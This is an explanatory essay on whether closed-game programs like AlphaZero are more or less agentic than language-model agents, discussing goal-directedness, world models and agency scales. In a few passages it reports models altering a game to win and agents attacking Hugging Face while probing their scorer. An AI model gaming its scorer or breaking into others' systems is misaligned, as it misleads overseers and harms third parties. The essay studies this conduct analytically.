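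In this hybrid, the written win condition sets the goal and the search looks for moves that achieve it. When Gemini plays the same game directly, it has to interpret the rules, keep track of the goal and choose the moves. The goal can therefore sit in different places even though the language model and the game description are the same.

The language model's mistakes can still affect the goal of the search. Gin rummy, a card game with several stages of scoring, was the hardest to write. After 500 attempts, the program still failed roughly a fifth of its tests, and Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the scoring caused the failures. Even a program that passes every test may be missing a rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues that a program can accurately predict the moves of random games and still be inadequate for play, because a rare rule may hardly ever come up in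 them. If the missing rule is an unusual way to win, the search will find good moves for a slightly different game.

### Agents that can act on their scorer

AlphaZero can't change its win condition, because every action it can take is a legal move on the board, and no move changes the code that scores the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this kind of separation with Alexei, who plays a video game and can affect it only through the controller, and contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change.

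A language-model agent with access to a computer is more like Emmy, because it may be able to reach the program that scores its work. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), researchers told language models to win at noughts and crosses, and the models sometimes altered the game instead of playing it.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR based this on the agents' messages and written reasoning, but there was so much material that its investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

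If METR is right, the agents were choosing actions to get a passing score rather than to complete the task that the score was supposed to measure. In AlphaZero, the score rewards something other than checkmate only if someone artificially reverses the win condition. Nobody intended passing to differ from completing the task here, but it did because some of the tasks were impossible to complete as set.

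The same fact makes the incident weak evidence that the agents preferred the score to the task. An agent with an impossible task can only pass in some other way or fail, so it doesn't have to choose between the score and the task. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser depends on what an agent does when it faces that choice. A better experiment would give agents tasks they can do, with a scorer that they know rejects the correct solution and accepts a wrong one.

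## Whether closed-game agents are less or more agentic than language-model agents

A language-model agent that can access the program that scores it has options that AlphaZero lacks, so it looks more agentic. But AlphaZero plays to win more consistently than many language-model agents follow their instructions. There are three common arguments that closed-game programs are less agentic than language-model agents, and one that they are more agentic. People who use these arguments often mean different things by "agentic", which covers several properties besides goal-directedness.

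### Goals that come from outside

DeepMind decided that AlphaZero should win at chess. If a goal belongs to whoever chose it, winning is DeepMind's goal and the program is only a tool for reaching it. Someone who thinks a real agent needs goals of its own will then conclude that AlphaZero is hardly an agent.

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, describes our tools as extensions of our purposes. He thinks it is a metaphor to say that an automatic door knows when to open, and that such remarks prove nothing about the door. *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on his work, gives the example of a chess computer that "wants to take the bishop" and attributes to it at most an intentionality derived from its programmers. Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*).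 Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, discusses a similar worry that computers' symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only because people give it to them.

The fact that people chose AlphaZero's goal can't make it less agentic than a language-model agent, because people chose the language-model agent's goals too. Developers set its training targets and users write its instructions. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the Singapore government's framework for such systems, which describes agents as working towards a "user-defined goal". Searle's argument applies to every computer program, so he would say that neither kind of agent is agentic at all.

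Dennett went further and argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection shaped people much as engineers shape a robot. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion doesn't establish this for the contents of thoughts. The dispute doesn't help to compare one machine with another, though it matters for comparing people with machines.

A better version of the argument depends on how a system acquired its goal, not on who chose it. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that a system is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. He contrasts AlexNet, a network that labels images, with DeepMind's network for playing Atari games. During training, AlexNet receives the right label after every image, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. The Atari network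 receives only points, and each action changes what happens next in the game. To do well, it has to learn to give up points now so that it can reach situations where it can score more.

The Atari network learns this by correcting its estimates with the following quantity:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. R is the immediate reward for that action, γ discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. Suppose an action has an estimate of 0.2 and earns no immediate reward, but the best action after it has an estimate of 0.7. Without a discount, R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) is 0.5, so training raises the estimate for the earlier action. Over many games, actions that only prepare for a reward gain high estimates.

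Butlin applies his view to several other systems:

| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Agent, according to Butlin |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Correct labels for separate images | No |
| A reinforcement learner, such as the Atari network | Rewards, while its actions affect what it sees next | Yes |
| The same system after its training has ended | The same history | Yes |
| A planner that doesn't learn | A search with a model that the programmer supplied | No |
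| A network that copies a reinforcement learner | Examples of the right action | No |
| A language model trained only to predict text | Existing text, which its outputs don't affect | No |

AlphaZero searches with a supplied rules engine, but unlike Butlin's planner, it also learns. Its evaluator learns from game results that AlphaZero's own moves produced, so a quiet move that prepares a win gets credit for the win. AlphaZero should therefore count as an agent on Butlin's view, even after training. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues' definition generally excludes a policy that has finished training, because it no longer adapts.

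The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's estimates should not count as an agent, however well it plays. This is awkward if we want "agent" to help predict behaviour, because two networks with different histories could play exactly the same moves. Butlin accepts this kind of consequence. He thinks even a perfect copy of a living adult that formed by chance would not be an agent at first.

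He also considers basing agency on reasoning at the moment of choice, which would favour AlphaZero because of its search. He objects that neither AlexNet nor the Atari network does much reasoning about a single output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

Butlin's verdict on language models applies to those trained only to predict text. Developers now often train them further with rewards for completing tasks, and when a task involves tools, each action affects what the model sees next. That seems to meet his condition. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaZero searches ahead this way, although people supplied its model.

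On Butlin's view, AlphaZero is more of an agent than a plain language model and about as much of an agent as a language model that learned from rewards on long tasks. People chose the rewards in both cases, but on this view that makes no difference.

### Parts that come apart

AlphaZero's code has separate parts, including a test that scores checkmate, a loop that compares moves and a network that estimates results. None of these parts wants to win. One could infer that nothing in the program does, and that it only looks like an agent because we think of it as one player. This inference is harder to make about a language-model agent because a single network performs most of the functions.

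A whole can do things that none of its parts can, as when a bicycle carries someone to work. Butlin distinguishes between functions and goals. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can do it well or badly, but the heart isn't an agent, and the goals belong to the animal. Similarly, we can say that the function of AlphaZero's evaluator is to be accurate, while the program as a whole has the goal of winning.

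Searle rejected an appeal to the whole system in his best-known thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

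Suppose that a woman memorised AlphaZero's whole program and worked out its moves in her head as strings of digits, without knowing that they describe a game. She would beat strong players without wanting to beat them. This may show that the program doesn't understand chess or care about the result, but goal-directedness is about whether the choices depend on an outcome. If someone reversed the scoring of finished games in the rules she had memorised, she would start to avoid giving checkmate near the end of a game. Her moves would then serve a different result, though she wouldn't know why they had changed.

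Searle also objected that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for a mind, we would have to count many things that obviously don't think. The intervention test is stricter. AlphaZero's rules engine, for example, takes inputs and produces outputs, but it applies the same rules to both players and favors neither result.

A program with separate parts can be harder to redirect than one in which a single network does nearly everything. That might matter, because a goal seems less firmly a program's own if a programmer can replace it by editing one line. If a programmer reversed the win condition but left the network unchanged, AlphaZero would probably keep playing the opening for the old result. In the trading simulation that Menon and colleagues used, the GPT and Gemini models switched goals as soon as the researchers rewrote the instruction.

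### Foresight that people supplied

AlphaZero can compute exactly what position any move leads to because programmers wrote the rules engine. A language-model agent has no such engine for the world, so any foresight it has must come from what it learned. This seems to make the language-model agent more agentic, especially to those who think foresight is central to agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), for example, holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently.

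Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a mathematical reason to connect learned foresight with broad ability. They prove that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a model of its environment. By a model they mean the chance that each action leads from one state to another. The theorem has these conditions:

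- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the effects of actions don't change over time.
- Some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the full state of the environment.
- The agent takes a goal as input and always acts the same way given the same goal and history.
- For every goal with up to n steps, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

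The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose an action leads to a certain state 30 per cent of the time, and a researcher wants to learn this from the agent's behaviour. The researcher asks the agent to try the action ten times and aim for the state to follow either at most k times or more than k times. The agent has to begin with a different move for each option, so its first move reveals which one it is aiming for. An ideal agent will choose "more than k" when k is 2 or less, and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30 per cent.

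If P is the true chance, the error in the estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 steps. An agent that reliably achieves longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Its model can still have large relative errors for rare events. If the true chance is 0.001, the allowed error for goals of up to 101 steps is almost 0.005, nearly five times that chance.

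Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the last condition, but the extracted models still had a low average error, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the next state, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the chances of each outcome.

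*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions, so the result also covers agents that can't see the full state and agents that act partly at random, as language models usually do. For agents that act at random, the failure rate δ has to be below one half, and the extracted model is less accurate. The paper also shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

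The theorem doesn't apply directly to AlphaZero, because captured pieces never return in chess, so many positions can't lead back to earlier ones, and because AlphaZero accepts no goals as input. It therefore gives no reason to expect a full model of chess inside AlphaZero's network. Language-model agents do accept goals, but nobody has shown that one comes close to the best possible chance of success across such a wide range of them. The theorem shows only that if an agent is this general, it must have learned how its world works. AlphaZero doesn't need to learn this because the rules engine supplies the knowledge and the program has only one goal.

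AlphaZero searches with rules its programmers supplied, while MuZero searches with a model it learned. The two play about equally well and seem equally directed at winning, so it is doubtful that supplying a program's foresight makes it less goal-directed. But MuZero depends less on what its designers knew, which is a reason to call it more autonomous. Butlin similarly holds that planners relying on a programmer's model have little autonomy. The argument from foresight is convincing as a claim about autonomy in this sense.

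Even so, it is unclear how much foresight language models have. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, doubts that they have any. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model imitates people who have a model of the world, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel thinks language models contain the best world models anyone has made so far.

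Some of this disagreement comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use it for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, probes found a rough map of the current grid inside a language model. Richens and colleagues would not call that a world model, because it doesn't predict what an action will change. Gemini's success at writing rules engines for small games is better evidence of foresight in their sense, because those programs return the position after each move. But Gemini worked from a description of the rules, which a real workplace doesn't provide.

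### A definite goal

Sutton's main objection to language models is that they have no goal, which points to the opposite ranking, with closed-game agents as the more agentic. He holds that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, because without one there is no right or wrong thing to do. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets the reward. A language model that imitates text has no such standard, so one reply is as good as another. AlphaZero has a goal that fits in a few lines of code, and every finished game shows whether the goal was achieved.

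Patel objected that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this isn't a real goal because predicting a token has no effect on which token comes next. Butlin rules out plain language models for much the same reason. Sutton's reply holds for training on existing text, but when the model generates text, each token becomes part of its next input.

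Patel then raised the harder case of language models trained with rewards for solving mathematical problems. Such models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he thought they clearly have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics differs from learning about the physical world because it mostly involves working out the consequences of assumptions, as ordinary planning does. But he agreed that these models can have the goal of finding a proof and that they are "in some way given that goal".

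This concession weakens the argument a good deal. If rewards can give a language model a goal in mathematics, then language models don't inherently lack goals. Chess resembles mathematics in the way Sutton describes, since the rules determine the consequences of every move. His distinction therefore groups AlphaZero with the mathematical models and separates both from models that have only imitated text. He could still say that neither AlphaZero nor the mathematical models have learned from experience of the physical world, but that criticism concerns knowledge more than goals.

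A language-model agent also gets a goal from its instruction, but that goal is less precise than AlphaZero's because the instruction can be vague and other influences can pull the agent away from it. Sutton's argument is therefore partly right, since we can say exactly what AlphaZero's play should achieve but often can't do the same for a language-model agent.

Yet a definite goal doesn't make something much of an agent. A thermostat has a definite target, but few people would call it more agentic than a person who isn't sure what she wants from her career. A defender of Sutton's ranking needs to add that AlphaZero finds new and difficult ways to reach its goal, while a thermostat only switches the heating on and off. That is true, but the ranking then depends on how well a system pursues its goal as well as on how clear the goal is.

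### Scores for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score how agentic a system is on four separate dimensions, each from 0 to 5, instead of treating it as a single question. They don't require an agent to have anything like human beliefs or desires. Their examples include AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that they assess with access to tools such as control of a web browser.

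| Dimension | What the score reflects | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much it can do without outside direction | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy | How much it can change its surroundings, and how much they matter to people | 1 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | How complicated a goal it can pursue | 2 | 4 |
| Generality | How many kinds of task it can do | 1 | 3 |

AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a simulated game and can't change the rules. Claude mostly acts through people who read its answers, but it can also operate a computer, which raises its score to 3. On goal complexity, AlphaGo pursues one goal through a complicated series of moves, while Claude can coordinate several. AlphaGo plays only Go, whereas Claude can use language, analyse problems and operate software. AlphaZero would probably score the same as AlphaGo. Its learning method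 works for several board games, which would fit level 2 for generality, but each trained network plays only one.

The tie on autonomy is less convincing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a 3 because people have to start and end its games, deal with technical problems and follow tournament rules. Within a game, though, AlphaGo needs no help. They describe a level 4 system as one that can do every task independently in certain circumstances, and a Go game seems to qualify. A critic could also argue for a lower score, because AlphaGo never has to decide what to work on. The scores are informed judgements, and other researchers might place the same systems a level higher or lower.

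Working from vague objectives, which Sutton counts against language models, also raises an agent's rating for goal complexity. To reach level 5, an agent must be able to interpret objectives that people have left vague and generate its own goals. AlphaZero never needs to interpret its goal because the goal is exact, which supports a low rating on this scale but a high one on Sutton's view.

The Claude scores are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a profile to change when developers add to a model, even if the model itself stays the same. They think better reasoning can increase both autonomy and goal complexity, memory lets an agent pursue a goal for longer, and tools and wide use increase its effect on the world. Later agents differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all these ways. Many reason at length before they act, keep records of earlier work and run for hours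 with little supervision.

The agents that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face broke into another company's systems and exchanged messages during the attack, so an efficacy score of 3 seems too low for them. They are also hard to place on the scale, because it separates environments where people have to act on the program's outputs from physical ones where the program handles objects, and an attack over a network needs neither a human intermediary nor a robot.

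Closed-game programs have changed much less on these dimensions. KataGo is far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, but it still plays only Go and affects only the board. Progress in language-model agents has therefore widened the gap in breadth.

### How strength and breadth can disagree

None of the four scores measures how strongly a system's choices depend on its goal. A program could score 1 on both efficacy and generality and still choose almost every move because it leads to a win. MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts a system's choices, comes closer. But it has to be calculated for a particular goal and set of choices, and a system doesn't score higher for being able to pursue other goals.

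The two kinds of measure can rank the same agents in opposite orders. In an invented example, a chess program and a language-model agent make many choices between two options, one of which serves the goal. The chess program picks the right option 99 per cent of the time in chess but can't do anything else, while the language-model agent picks it 80 per cent of the time in chess, share trading and software repair.

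| | Chess | Share trading | Software repair | Number of tasks it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program: MEG in bits per choice | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Language-model agent: MEG in bits per choice | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 3 |

The chess program is more strongly goal-directed in chess, but the language-model agent is goal-directed in more tasks. Adding up the bits doesn't settle which is more agentic, because the totals depend on which tasks are included. Over these three tasks, the chess program is slightly ahead, with 0.92 bits against about 0.83. If we add a fourth task on which the language-model agent does as well as on the first three, its total rises to about 1.11 and it moves ahead.

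Test results suggest that this can happen outside an invented example. Lehrach and colleagues found that the search beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in the games they tested without hidden information, although Gemini can do many other things that the search can't. These wins suggest that the search's moves served the goal of winning more reliably, but they may partly reflect greater skill rather than a stronger pursuit of that goal.

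Most of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not fully use their abilities, whereas AlphaZero never cuts its search short. AlphaZero may therefore still pursue its goal more strongly than they do after accounting for differences in ability, but it can apply that effort only to its game.
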